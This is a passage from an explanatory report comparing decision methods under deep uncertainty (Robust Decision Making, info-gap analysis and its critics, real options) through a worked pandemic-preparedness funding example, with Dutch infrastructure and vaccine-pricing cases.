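*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* compares RDM with a full probabilistic analysis of an investment at the Port of Los Angeles. The two methods led to similar recommendations. The probabilistic analysis also estimated the port's expected savings, while RDM showed which uncertainties mattered to the decision and where more research would help. The two methods are less likely to agree on an unlisted hazard, because the probabilistic analysis would be based on little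 science.

Lempert's recent work puts more weight on how people reach decisions together. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that people should manage uncertainty through the actions they choose, without relying on science to remove it first. He adds in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that relying on predictions can undermine trust when conditions are complex and deeply uncertain. He thinks methods such as RDM, which use several models and involve the public in working out solutions, can repair the damaged conversations among experts, decision-makers and the public.

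If that is the purpose, hidden weights do less harm, provided all participants can see the ranges and argue about them. But whether people who use RDM trust one another more or choose better is a factual question. Lempert and his colleagues said in 2006 that the claim of better decisions would need empirical testing. Mogensen and Thorstad think RDM is too young to have a useful track record, since the decisions it informs take decades to play out. The Colorado River study, for example, looks ahead to 2060.

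## Measuring how wrong an estimate can be with info-gap analysis

In *info-gap analysis*, the analyst works outwards from a best estimate, so the method doesn't need the range of futures on which a failure count in Robust Decision Making depends. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed it from his work on the reliability of mechanical systems. The name refers to the gap between what a decision-maker knows and what they would need to know to decide responsibly. *Introduction to Quantitative Info-Gap Decision Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2026) presents the method as a way to handle deep uncertainty, "especially when probability distributions are unavailable or highly uncertain".

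### Estimate, nested sets and standard

An info-gap model has three parts: a best estimate, a family of sets around it, and a standard that the plan must meet. In the worked example, the uncertain quantity is the match, m. The funder's best estimate of it, written m̃, might be 1, which means that the funder expects exactly the hazard the vaccine was built for. The set U(h) contains every possible match that differs from the estimate by no more than h:

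U(h) = all m from 0 to 1 with |m − m̃| ≤ h

Ben-Haim calls h the *horizon of uncertainty*. At h = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and the set for any larger h contains the sets for all smaller h. *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019) gives these two properties as the axioms of any info-gap model. The analyst does not specify how large the error is or assume that small errors are more likely than large ones.

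The standard is a tolerable loss, L. *Info-gap robustness* is the largest error in the estimate that a plan can bear while still meeting the standard:

ĥ(a, L) = max { h ≥ 0 : loss(a, m) ≤ L for every m in U(h) }

Here a is the plan and loss(a, m) is its loss when the match is m. The analyst calculates ĥ for each plan and prefers the plan with the largest ĥ.

### When the estimate is the named hazard

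Suppose the funder's estimate is m̃ = 1. The worst match in U(h) is then 1 − h, at which the specific bet loses 110 + 900h and the generic programme loses 506 + 100h. Setting each loss equal to L gives the robustness:

specific bet: (L − 110) / 900

generic programme: (L − 506) / 100

Both are capped at 1, because the match cannot fall below 0. The figures assume that a hazard occurs. If none does, neither plan loses more than 10.

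A funder who insists on losing no more than 110 gets no robustness from the specific bet, since the smallest error in the estimate would break the standard. Ben-Haim draws the general lesson that a plan has no robustness for achieving exactly the result that the best estimate predicts. More robustness requires a looser standard. Each extra 0.1 of tolerable error raises the loss the funder must accept by 90 for the specific bet, but by only 10 for the generic programme.

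The two robustness curves therefore cross at L = 555.5, where each plan can withstand an error of 0.495. A funder who will tolerate only a lower L prefers the specific bet, and one who will tolerate a higher L prefers the generic programme. Ben-Haim uses the term "innovation dilemma" for choices like this, in which one option looks better on the best estimate but is also more uncertain. At this estimate, a mixture is never more robust than the better pure option, so info-gap analysis gives the funder no reason to split the budget here.

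### When the estimate is a poor match

Now suppose the funder's best estimate of the match is m̃ = 0.3, at which the specific bet loses 740 and the generic programme loses 576. The robustness of the specific bet is then (L − 740) / 900, and that of the generic programme is (L − 576) / 100. Each formula applies until the plan can meet the standard at every possible match.

| Tolerable loss (L) | Specific bet, estimate 1 | Generic programme, estimate 1 | Specific bet, estimate 0.3 | Generic programme, estimate 0.3 |
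|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.21 | fails | fails | fails |
| 540 | 0.48 | 0.34 | fails | fails |
| 600 | 0.54 | 0.94 | fails | 0.24 |
| 700 | 0.66 | any error | fails | any error |
| 900 | 0.88 | any error | 0.18 | any error |

"Fails" means the plan breaks the standard even if the estimate is exactly right. With an estimate of 1, a funder who would tolerate a loss of 300 buys the vaccine. With an estimate of 0.3, neither plan meets that standard, and the funder would have to tolerate a loss of at least 576 for either plan to be acceptable. The generic programme is more robust at every tolerable loss from 576 to 1,010, above which neither plan can fail. With the lower estimate, the vaccine is no longer the better choice at any tolerable loss.

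Ben-Haim also measures how easily a plan could do better than expected. *Opportuneness* is the smallest error in the estimate that would make a windfall possible:

β̂(a, W) = min { h ≥ 0 : loss(a, m) ≤ W for at least one m in U(h) }

W is the windfall target, a smaller loss than the estimate predicts. A lower value of β̂ is better, because a smaller favourable surprise is enough to reach the target. β̂ isn't a probability, since the model doesn't describe how likely such a surprise is. With an estimate of 0.3, the specific bet could bring the loss down to 300 if the match were 0.49 higher than estimated. The generic programme cannot reach that target, because it loses at least 506 when a hazard comes. The generic programme is the more robust plan here, but the specific bet offers the larger windfall. When the estimate is 1, no windfall is possible, because the match cannot be any better.

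### Sniedovich's criticism

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, of the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap analysis since late 2006. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he disputes Ben-Haim's claim that info-gap analysis is "radically different" from earlier theories and proves that its robustness calculation is a case of maximin.

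In his version, the funder chooses a plan and names an error, h. Nature then picks the worst match within that error. The funder scores h if the plan still meets the standard and 0 otherwise. In the example with an estimate of 1 and a tolerable loss of 300, a funder who buys the vaccine and names an error of 0.2 scores 0.2. Naming 0.25 scores 0 because the worst loss would be 335. The best possible score is 0.21, which is the vaccine's info-gap robustness.

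Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, also says that info-gap's measure is the same as a much older one, the *radius of stability*. He traces it back to at least 1962, when two mathematicians used the term for the largest circle within which a formula remains stable. Engineers later used the same idea to describe how far they could strain a system before it began to break down.

Sniedovich's most serious objection is that the measure is local. It depends only on how far the estimate is from the nearest value that causes failure, not on how wide the range of possible values is. With an estimate of 1 and a tolerable loss of 300, the specific bet's robustness is 0.21 whether the match could fall as low as 0.5 or as low as 0. Under severe uncertainty the estimate may be badly wrong, so he sees no reason to examine values near it more closely than others. In *Frequently Asked Questions about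 Info-Gap Decision Theory* he compares the method to feeding a rumour into a model and calling the output a robust decision.

Sniedovich illustrates this with an investor who divides money between two assets and requires a final value of at least 10. If the estimated values of the assets are 16 and 14, the most robust portfolio has 60 per cent in the first asset. If both estimates are 20, it has half in each asset. As the first estimate rises from 10 to 20 and the second falls from 20 to 10, the share in the first asset rises from zero to 100 per cent.

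### Replies from Ben-Haim and Sprenger

Ben-Haim has denied that the method is maximin, arguing that an info-gap model has no worst case. Ben-Gad and colleagues explain that this is because the horizon of uncertainty has no upper limit. That is true of many info-gap models, but it doesn't refute Sniedovich's proof, because robustness uses the worst case within each set, which exists even when the sets grow without limit.

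Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, independently examined the relationship and proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a funder who fixes a tolerable loss and one who fixes the size of error to allow for choose the same plan, provided the two numbers correspond. In the worked example with an estimate of 1, a funder who allows for an error of 0.3 and minimises the worst loss buys the vaccine, whose loss is then at most 380. A funder who starts with a tolerable loss of 380 also buys it.

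Maximising info-gap robustness and minimising the worst loss can rank plans differently when losses jump or stay flat as the error grows. If losses jump, two plans can be equally robust even though one has a smaller worst loss at every horizon of uncertainty. If losses stay flat, two plans can have the same worst loss even though one would tolerate a larger error.

Ben-Haim responded in 2007 to the charge that the method is local by saying that the sets expand, "usually boundlessly", as the horizon grows. Sniedovich answered, correctly, that the calculation stops at the first failure, so whatever lies beyond it cannot change the result. Suppose one plan fails only when the match is between 0.85 and 0.9, and another fails whenever it is below 0.8. With an estimate of 1, the first plan has a robustness of 0.1 and the second 0.2, although the first plan works almost everywhere.

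The philosopher Jan Sprenger took a more favourable view in a 2011 paper that Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). Sprenger argued that scientists can apply the method directly to their best model, without averaging several models. In a 2010 abstract, he had written that local approaches are "often without alternative", because specifying everything a full analysis needs, such as degrees of belief, is very often guesswork. He accepted much of the criticism, including that the best model may be biased, that the way the analyst measures errors can change the answer, and that the results can mislead when small changes have irregular effects. He left it to scientists to judge whether these problems matter in a particular case.

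### Which claims survive when the estimate is a guess

Sniedovich's mathematical claims hold whatever the quality of the estimate, but they matter more to whether the method is new than to its use. He says himself that using maximin is not the fault. Info-gap analysis can also lead the funder to a different choice from maximin applied to the whole loss table. A funder using maximin always chooses the generic programme, whereas one using info-gap analysis buys the vaccine if the estimate is 1 and the tolerable loss is below 555.5.

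In the worked example, the objection that the method is local is weaker than it looks, because only one quantity is uncertain and a better match always means a smaller loss. At a tolerable loss of 700, the generic programme meets the standard at any match, so it succeeds whenever the specific bet does, whatever the estimate or probabilities. The estimate affects the robustness figures and determines which standards look achievable, but it does not change the order of two plans that can both meet the standard. A funder could leave out the estimate and report the match that each plan needs.

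The objection becomes serious when a second quantity is uncertain. Suppose the generic programme may also deliver only a fraction d of its planned protection, as in the tests with Robust Decision Making, while the vaccine delivers in full. Let the best estimate of d be 1, and let h be the possible error in both quantities. With a tolerable loss of 700 and an estimated match of 1, the specific bet stays within that limit for errors up to 0.66 and the generic programme for errors up to 0.34. If the estimated match is 0.5, these figures fall to 0.16 and 0.28. The ranking reverses at an estimated match of 0.64. Neither plan succeeds in every case where the other does, so which one ranks higher depends on the starting estimate.

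The result also depends on how the errors are scaled. The calculation treats an error of 0.1 in the match as equivalent to an error of 0.1 in delivery. If delivery can be wrong by only a third as much as the match, the generic programme's robustness at an estimated match of 1 rises from 0.34 to 0.81, making it more robust than the specific bet. This is Sprenger's point about how errors are measured. A funder who knows little about either quantity will struggle to justify any particular scale.

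Sprenger's defence therefore works best when some evidence supports the estimate. For a universal influenza vaccine, a funder could draw on laboratory tests against many strains. Even without precise probabilities, such evidence can make small errors more plausible than large ones, which makes the distance to failure informative. For an unlisted hazard, an estimated match of 0.3 or 0.8 would be little more than a guess. If large errors are as plausible as small ones, a larger robustness figure doesn't justify more confidence. The analyst can still repeat the calculation from several estimates and report where the preferred plan changes.

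### Inspections, infected herds and defence budgets

Published security applications choose the starting point in different ways. In *Inspections to Avert Terrorism*, Moffitt, Stranlund and Field (2005) studied how many incoming shipping containers to inspect for a terrorist weapon when the chance of an attack is unknown. They required a minimum level of expected utility, which included the cost of inspections. Inspecting more containers always reduces the risk of a successful attack, but they found that it does not always increase robustness.

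Moffitt, Stranlund and Field's model is not strictly info-gap analysis, and they called it a generalisation. Sniedovich explains in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that it measures a plan's robustness by the number of possible cases in which the plan meets the standard, wherever those cases lie. The model therefore doesn't depend on an estimate, but it brings back the difficulty with counting futures.

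Troffaes and Gosling studied a similar problem, in which customs officials must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. They assumed a loss of 10 million units if an infected animal gets through and 100,000 if officials destroy the herd after a positive test. Testing costs rise steeply with the number of animals tested. The chance that any one animal is infected is uncertain, and the sets of possible values run from zero to h.

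| Tolerable expected loss | Animals to test | Highest infection rate the plan can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2 | about 1 in 4,800 |
| 1 million | 4 | about 1 in 2,300 |
| 3 million | 10 | about 1 in 680 |
| 4 million | 13 | about 1 in 460 |

In this model, more testing can also reduce robustness because of its cost. Testing 24 animals would cost 529,000, which would break the 500,000 standard even if every animal were healthy. Troffaes and Gosling compared these results with a conventional probabilistic analysis. When they assumed an average infection rate of 1 in 625, that analysis also recommended testing 10 animals, with an expected loss of about 3 million.

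The sets start at zero infection, so the officials do not have to guess a rate. The robustness figure is the infection rate at which the plan stops being acceptable. The cost of an outbreak is a much weaker part of the model because Troffaes and Gosling held it fixed. They report that the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak cost the UK government £2.6 billion, and that an outbreak of an unknown disease could cost from £0.5 billion to £6 billion.

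Ben-Gad and colleagues study a choice much closer to the preparedness funder's. A government decides how much to spend on defence and how to divide the money between precision weapons with advanced intelligence and large conventional forces. In their model, precision weapons reduce the damage from most attacks, while conventional forces do more to prevent extreme damage. The government has best estimates of the chance of an attack over a decade and the damage it would do, and either may be wrong by a given percentage. It sets a limit, expressed as a loss of consumption, on how far welfare may fall below the best result that the estimates predict.

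| Tolerable loss of consumption | Precision weapons (% of GDP) | Conventional forces (% of GDP) | Error the plan can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 4.0 | 14% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 6.2 | 30% |
| 20% | 7.6 | 11.6 | 67% |

As the government seeks more robustness, it spends more on both, but most of the extra money goes to conventional forces. Much of the change occurs because the budget triples. When Ben-Gad and colleagues fixed the budget at 20 per cent of GDP, the conventional share rose only from 54 to 61 per cent, for a robustness of 71 per cent. They chose the model's figures for illustration, and the shift follows from their assumption that conventional forces prevent extreme damage. A preparedness funder who made the same assumption about generic capacity would get a similar result, so the assumption needs evidence.

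They also conclude that maximising expected utility is "completely non-robust" to errors in the model. This is true only if the government will accept nothing less than the maximum. If it accepts a slightly worse result, the plan that maximises expected utility can tolerate some error, just as the specific bet can tolerate an error of 0.21 when the funder accepts a loss of 300.

The way they measure errors causes a further problem. Each probability may differ from its estimate by a percentage of that estimate, so an outcome that the government estimates at zero stays at zero, however large the percentage. A funder who used this model for preparedness, replacing levels of damage with a list of hazards, could allow for errors of 1,000 per cent and still leave out every unlisted hazard. The sets in the worked example avoid this because they add the error to the estimate instead of multiplying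 the estimate by it, so they reach a match of 0 from any starting point once the error is large enough.

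## Valuing the ability to decide later with real options

Apart from the California water agency's plan, which is reviewed every five years, the plans compared so far commit the whole budget at the start. A funder may be able to hold some money back until more is known, or spend it now on something that makes later action quicker or cheaper. A *real option* is an investment made now that gives the investor the ability, but not the obligation, to take a further step later. *Real options analysis and the value of flexibility for (wet) infrastructure* (Bos and Zwaneveld, 2014) gives the example of the ancient Greek philosopher Thales, who expected a rich olive harvest and cheaply bought the rights to use the olive presses around Miletus. The harvest was good, and he rented the presses out at a high price. If it had failed, he would have lost only what he paid for the rights.

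### What net present value leaves out

The *net present value* of a project is its expected benefits minus its expected costs, with later amounts discounted. The usual rule is to go ahead if it is positive. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in separate work, showed that this rule can fail when a project is hard to undo and useful information will arrive later. For example, a government that clears a forest for farmland cannot bring the forest back. If it waits, it can still clear the forest later, when it knows more about what the forest is worth. A calculation that compares only "clear now" with "never clear" omits the option to wait. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought a related idea from finance to a wide audience in a 1994 book on business investment.

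*Quasi-option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open because information will arrive before it must be made. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it by comparing two people who both wait. One learns which future has come and then chooses, while the other has to choose without learning anything. In terms of losses, the difference between them is

quasi-option value = min over a of E[L(a, s)] − E[min over a of L(a, s)]

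Here E is the average over futures, weighted by their probabilities, and a is any option still available after waiting. In the first term the funder picks one option for all futures, and in the second the funder picks the best option for each future. The result is never negative, because the funder can always ignore the information.

Traeger also defines a *simple option value*, which is what it is worth to be able to act later even if nothing new is learned. Waiting is the better choice when

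quasi-option value + simple option value > net present value of acting now

A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) had already distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

Dixit and Pindyck define option value differently, as the best result when waiting is allowed minus the best result when the choice is now or never. It is therefore zero whenever acting at once is best. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses its title term for something very close to this. A funder who reads that a programme has an option value of $50 million should check which definition the analyst used.

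### Learning which hazard has come

In the worked example, suppose that a hazard is coming and that q is the chance that it is the named one. Replacing m with q in the earlier loss formulas gives each programme's expected loss. A funder who must choose without knowing which hazard is coming switches from the generic programme to the specific bet at q = 0.505.

A funder who learns the identity first buys the vaccine against the named hazard and the generic programme against an unlisted one. The expected loss is

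110q + 606(1 − q) = 606 − 496q

At q = 0.2 this is about 507, compared with 586 for the generic programme, so learning saves about 79. Learning saves the most, about 200, at q = 0.505, where the two programmes tie. If informed estimates of q range from 5 to 60 per cent, learning saves between about 20 and 200, so a funder can see that it is valuable without settling on one estimate.

These figures assume that both programmes work as well when bought after the hazard is identified as when bought in advance. In practice, late vaccines and late ventilation save fewer people. The table below keeps q at 0.2 and the costs unchanged, but reduces the protection that remains after waiting. Buying the generic programme at once is worth 414 compared with doing nothing, so waiting is better only when it is worth more than 414.

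| Protection remaining after waiting | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Total value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 414 | 79 | 493 | Wait |
| 90% | 372 | 71 | 443 | Wait |
| 80% | 330 | 63 | 393 | Buy now |
| 60% | 246 | 47 | 293 | Buy now |

Waiting breaks even if 84 per cent of the protection remains. If only 60 per cent remains, learning is still worth 47, but a funder who waits for it loses 121 more than one who buys the generic programme at once.

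The calculation changes if a hazard may never come, because waiting could then avoid the generic programme's net cost of 6. With 60 per cent of the protection remaining, waiting is better if the chance of a hazard is below about 4.7 per cent. The OECD describes a similar tension in climate policy, where both spending on control and the damage from delay may be irreversible. A preparedness funder risks paying for a vaccine that nobody needs, or waiting too long to prevent deaths.

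There is little evidence on how much quasi-option value matters in practice. The OECD cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value affected the decision considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In the worked example, the ordinary question of how much protection remains after a delay determines the choice.

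Waiting also has to bring relevant information. In *Reële opties en het waarderen van flexibiliteit bij infrastructuurprojecten*, a study for the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), van der Pol, Bos and Zwaneveld (2016) point out that postponing a road for five or ten years shows planners how traffic has grown, but postponing a dike for ten years reveals little about sea-level rise. Preparedness is more like the dike, because ten quiet years may teach a funder almost nothing about which unlisted hazard will come. Most of the useful information arrives with the hazard.

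### Paying now for a platform

If the information will arrive late, a funder can pay in advance to be able to use it quickly. Suppose a vaccine platform costs 4 now, and the funder can pay another 6 once a hazard is identified to adapt it and produce vaccines. Let r be the fraction of the damage that this late response prevents. The platform's loss is 4 if no hazard comes, and if one does it is

4 + 6 + 1,000 × (1 − r) = 1,010 − 1,000r

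The generic programme loses 606 to an unlisted hazard, so the platform does better only if r is above about 40 per cent. Against the named hazard, the generic programme loses only 506, so r must be above about 50 per cent. If the response prevents 60 per cent of the damage from either hazard, the platform loses 410 and does better than the generic programme in every future, including the one with no hazard, where it costs 2 less. But the specific bet still does much better against the named hazard, losing only 110.

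The payment of 4 distinguishes this from simply waiting. A funder who waits without preparing, and whose late programmes keep 60 per cent of their protection, loses 766 to an unlisted hazard. The platform cuts that loss to 410. The later payment of 6 is also optional. If the response would prevent 60 per cent of the damage, it is worth paying for only when the hazard threatens more than 10 of damage, so the funder can keep the money in a smaller outbreak.

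### Using a probability as a threshold

The platform beats doing nothing if its expected loss is lower. With p as the chance of any hazard and r at 60 per cent, this means

4(1 − p) + 410p < 1,000p, or p > 4/594, which is about 0.7 per cent

The funder only has to judge whether p is above or below its *break-even probability* of 0.7 per cent. This threshold applies to the whole period for which the payment of 4 keeps the platform ready. If that is ten years, a hazard with a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year would easily exceed it, since its chance over the decade is above 9 per cent.

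| Damage the late response prevents | Chance of a hazard at which the platform breaks even with doing nothing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 4.3% |

The generic programme and a platform each prevent 40 per cent of the damage from an unlisted hazard. The programme breaks even at 1.5 per cent, but the platform breaks even at 1 per cent because the funder pays most of its cost only if a hazard comes.

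The choice between the platform and the specific bet is harder because it depends on both p and q. With r at 60 per cent and p at 10 per cent, the specific bet is better only if the named hazard accounts for more than 73 per cent of arrivals. That threshold rises to 79 per cent when p is 5 per cent, and when p is below about 2 per cent the platform is better whatever the named hazard's share. Someone who believes that share will be at most 60 per cent can choose the platform without estimating p, as long as r is in fact 60 per cent.

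Van der Pol and colleagues use the same reasoning for roads. Suppose a project costs €100 million and reserving land for an extra lane would add €10 million. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the lane will be needed, the reservation has to save €20 million to break even. At 10 per cent, it has to save €100 million, as much as the whole project costs. An option that costs €1 million breaks even at a 5 per cent chance of saving €20 million. They conclude that cheap options can pay off even when unlikely to be used. A rough calculation is often enough to rule out very expensive options.

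### Dutch locks and dikes

The most detailed public examples of real options in planning for uncertain hazards come from Dutch water infrastructure. Van der Pol and colleagues studied a barrier at Zwartsluis, built in 1958, which normally stands open and closes when the water is too high or too low. Closures blocked ships on about 16 days a year. The government could keep the barrier and add flood doors, or build a lock that would let ships through all year. In the original cost-benefit analysis, which was based on 20 days of closure a year, the cheapest lock would cost €4.2 million more than its benefits were worth.

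That analysis treated the choice as now or never. Van der Pol and colleagues added a second decision ten years later, when officials would know whether closures had risen to 28, 40 or 60 days a year and could still build the lock. They valued this option under three sets of probabilities, assuming either that damage to shipping rises in proportion to the days of closure or that it rises faster because long closures force companies to find other transport.

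| Chances of 20, 28, 40 and 60 days | Value of the option, proportional damage | Better first step | Value of the option, faster-rising damage | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | €1.3 million | Build now | €13.2 million | Build now |
| 50%, 35%, 10%, 5% | €0.3 million | Keep barrier | €3.2 million | Build now |
| 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% | €0 | Keep barrier | €1.2 million | Keep barrier |

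Depending on the assumptions, the same option is worth anything from nothing to €13.2 million. Van der Pol and colleagues consider the equal chances in the first row extreme, but the option is still worth up to €3.2 million in the other rows. It is worth most in the three cases where the government should not use it, because frequent closures make a later lock valuable but an immediate lock even more valuable. An analyst who reported only a large option value could easily give the impression that the government should wait. The government chose a more expensive lock, which had the worst balance of measured costs and benefits but did better on safety and on preserving residents' views.

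Other Dutch cases support acting in steps. CPB's *A cost-effectiveness analysis to prepare the 'Afsluitdijk' for the future* (2011) found that repairing this sea dike in stages would be several hundred million euros cheaper than strengthening it all at once, and still safe enough. Bos and Zwaneveld concluded that finding the options is usually more important than pricing them, because an option that does best in every scenario does not need to be priced. They warned that refining the estimates can make an analysis harder to explain without making it much more accurate. The Dutch guideline for cost-benefit analysis did not adopt real options as standard practice, and according to *Benefits and limitations of real options analysis*, flood planners hardly use the method.

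In *Building Bridges*, Schöttler, Van der Pol and colleagues (2022) apply these lessons to vaccines. They recommend that planners define what a vaccine programme may have to adapt to, then list the ways its timing, scale, technology and research could be flexible. Planners would then test each option under several scenarios and estimate its value only roughly. Schöttler and colleagues did not value any options themselves, and they call for future research to do this for vaccine platforms and factories.

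### Warning time and the 100-day goal

The platform's value depends on *warning time*, the time between identifying a hazard and suffering most of its damage. CEPI's goal is to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Developers took about eleven months from the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence to the first emergency authorisations. In its 2026 strategy, CEPI still presents the 100 days as a goal.

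Even 100 days can be too long to wait for a vaccine. If infections double every week, 1,000 infections become about 20 million in 100 days. If masks, testing and clean air lengthen the doubling time to three weeks, they become about 27,000. Generic measures like these can therefore provide the time a vaccine platform needs. The 100 days also end before most people have been vaccinated. In the plan that Glennerster, Snyder and Tan priced, vaccinating 70 per cent of the world takes six months even with spare factories.

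In the worked example, suppose the platform's response prevents 60 per cent of the damage from a slow hazard but only 20 per cent from a fast one. Against unlisted hazards, the platform then has a lower expected loss than the generic programme only if fewer than 49 per cent of them are fast. This assumes that the generic programme works equally well against both, as masks and clean air might. If the programme consists mostly of factories that have to switch products, its protection against a fast hazard might also fall to 20 per cent, and the platform would have the lower expected loss unless nearly all unlisted hazards were fast. A funder therefore needs to know what a generic programme contains before comparing it with a platform.

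### Idle capacity and routine production

A platform that nobody uses for years may not work when a hazard arrives, because staff leave, equipment ages and suppliers close. Gouglas and Marsh allowed for this risk when they estimated the chances of CEPI's projects.

Suppose a working platform would prevent 60 per cent of the damage, and the chance that it still works is w. If a hazard comes, the expected loss with the platform is 1,004 − 594w, so the platform beats the generic programme against an unlisted hazard only when w is above 67 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of failure each year, w drops below that level in the eighth year. The funder can pay for upkeep. In Glennerster, Snyder and Tan's plan, annual maintenance costs a twelfth of the initial investment. At that rate, ten years of upkeep would cost the funder 3.3 and raise the platform's break-even probability over the decade from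 0.7 to 1.2 per cent. A fair comparison must also include upkeep for generic capacity, since stored masks expire and air filters wear out.

Factories can avoid some of this decay by making routine vaccines in quiet years on lines that can switch to a new pathogen. Their staff keep their skills, and sales cover part of the cost. Governments currently give manufacturers little reason to build such lines. Before paying for a vaccine, many governments carry out a *health technology assessment*, which compares its cost with its benefits to patients and the health system. Conventional assessments do not count the protection that a flexible line provides against future pandemics, so they value a vaccine from such a line the same as an equally good one from a line that can make nothing else.

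Researchers have suggested estimating the missing value with surveys of what people would pay, models of the whole economy, or cost-benefit analysis. Any estimate would be rough, but leaving the value out treats it as zero. A break-even calculation is one way to begin. Suppose a flexible line costs $50 million more than an ordinary one and has a 5 per cent chance of facing a hazard during its lifetime. The extra cost is worthwhile if the line would avert at least $1 billion of damage when the hazard came, which is 0.1 per cent of the damage in the worked example.

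### Pricing a vaccine as a chain of options

A company developing a vaccine can stop after each stage. Engelen and Cassimon (2025) argue in *The role of the right valuation method* that companies overestimate the price they need when they ignore this option. They wrote after critics accused the Danish company Bavarian Nordic of charging unfairly high prices for its mpox vaccine, reportedly $55 to $141 a dose.

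Their calculation uses a fictitious vaccine. Discovery costs $9 million, and preclinical work, three clinical trials, approval and launch bring the total to $228 million over nine years. The vaccine has about a 24 per cent chance of getting through every stage, and if it does, the company sells 100 million doses. At $3.50 a dose, a standard net present value calculation gives an expected loss of $38.3 million, and the company would need $7.28 a dose to break even.

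Engelen and Cassimon then value the project as a *compound option*, an option that leads to further options. Paying for discovery gives the company the right to pay for preclinical work, which gives it the right to pay for the first trial, and so on. At $3.50 a dose, they value this chain at $7.6 million, just below the $9 million that discovery costs. The project breaks even at $3.78 a dose, and the subsidy needed to raise the price from $3.50 to the break-even level falls from $378 million to $28 million.

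The choice of method can greatly change the calculated price, but the calculation does not give a fair price for the mpox vaccine, whose costs are not public. The standard calculation already allows for projects that end when a trial fails. The option model adds the company's ability to stop when the market disappoints, and values that ability by assuming that the project's return has a standard deviation of 72.45 per cent a year. A purchase agreement that guarantees price and volume would remove much of that variation and so reduce the option's value. The two methods also use different interest rates, 10 per cent for the standard calculation and 2.97 per cent for the option model, so the gap between the prices does not measure flexibility alone.

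The company gains from being able to abandon a vaccine that looks unprofitable, but a preparedness funder may need that vaccine most when there is no market for it. A cheaper contract that lets the company stop may therefore give the funder less protection than a more expensive one that commits the company to finish.

### Option values without probabilities

Engelen and Cassimon could base their measure of variation on published financial data, but no comparable data exist for an unlisted hazard. Kwakkel (2020), in *Is real options analysis fit for purpose in supporting climate adaptation planning*, argues that the method is unsuitable for climate adaptation for reasons that also apply to preparedness.

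Kwakkel observes that an option's value depends on which plan without options it is compared with, and that the right plan for this comparison is usually unclear. In the worked example, a platform that prevents 60 per cent of the damage saves 590 compared with doing nothing when a hazard comes. Compared with the generic programme, it saves 196 against an unlisted hazard and 96 against the named one. Compared with the specific bet, it loses an extra 300 if the named hazard comes. An analyst could therefore make the platform look good by comparing it only with doing nothing. Adding the platform to the loss table as another row avoids this problem, because the funder can then compare it with every alternative.

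He also argues that real options analysis relies on probabilities for its scenarios, and that these are meaningless over the long periods involved in climate adaptation. This is a serious objection to putting a single figure on an option's value, as the Dutch barrier shows, but a weaker one to calculating break-even probabilities. Van der Pol and colleagues distinguish three ways to use a decision tree. Only one assigns probabilities to the scenarios, while the others list the result on each branch or find the probability at which the choice changes. *A novel illustration of real options analysis* describes how the method was part of two actual decisions in New Zealand, a flood plan and a coastal strategy, both of which looked 100 years ahead under deep uncertainty.

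To use a break-even probability, someone still has to judge whether the true probability is above or below it. That is easy when the threshold is 0.7 per cent over ten years and a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 has a chance of nearly 1 per cent a year. It is harder when the platform competes with the specific bet, because the threshold for q may be 73 per cent, and an expert who thinks influenza will cause most serious pandemics could reasonably put q above or below that. Waiting may reveal the probabilities themselves, as the OECD suggests, if a hazard recurs often enough to leave a record, but a hazard that has never happened may leave no record until it causes a disaster.

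Kwakkel's other objection is that the expected value of an option need not occur in any scenario. For the Dutch barrier, with four equally likely scenarios and faster-rising damage, the option to build later is worth €13.2 million on average, but the gain is nothing in two scenarios, €11.8 million in the third and €40.9 million in the fourth. The same is true of any average, including the expected losses in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so the objection is not specific to real options. It matters more for a funder who makes one large investment than for one who makes many small ones, because gains and losses from many independent investments tend to average out.

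## How the methods rank the same choice and why they differ

For the same $10 billion, the methods' recommendations range from all generic to all vaccine. The table lists each recommendation, the inputs the funder had to supply, and one change that would reverse the recommendation. Losses are in billions of dollars, and "vaccine" means the specific bet.

| Method | Recommendation | What the funder supplies | A change that reverses it |
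|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | All generic if the named hazard makes up less than 50.5% of arrivals, otherwise all vaccine | The named hazard's share of arrivals | A share on the other side of 50.5% |
| Maximin | All generic | The list of futures | A hazard that nothing can stop: buy nothing |
| Minimax regret | 50.5% generic, 49.5% vaccine | The list of futures and of affordable options | A second named hazard with its own vaccine: all generic |
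| Robust Decision Making, failure above 700 | At least 77% generic | The failure threshold and the range of each uncertain factor | A threshold of 500: vaccine |
| Info-gap, estimated match 0.3, tolerable loss 700 | All generic | The estimate and the tolerable loss | An estimate of 1 and a tolerable loss below 555.5: vaccine |
| Real options, late response prevents 60% of damage | Platform ahead of generic programme | How much a late response prevents, which depends on warning time | Below about 40%: generic programme |

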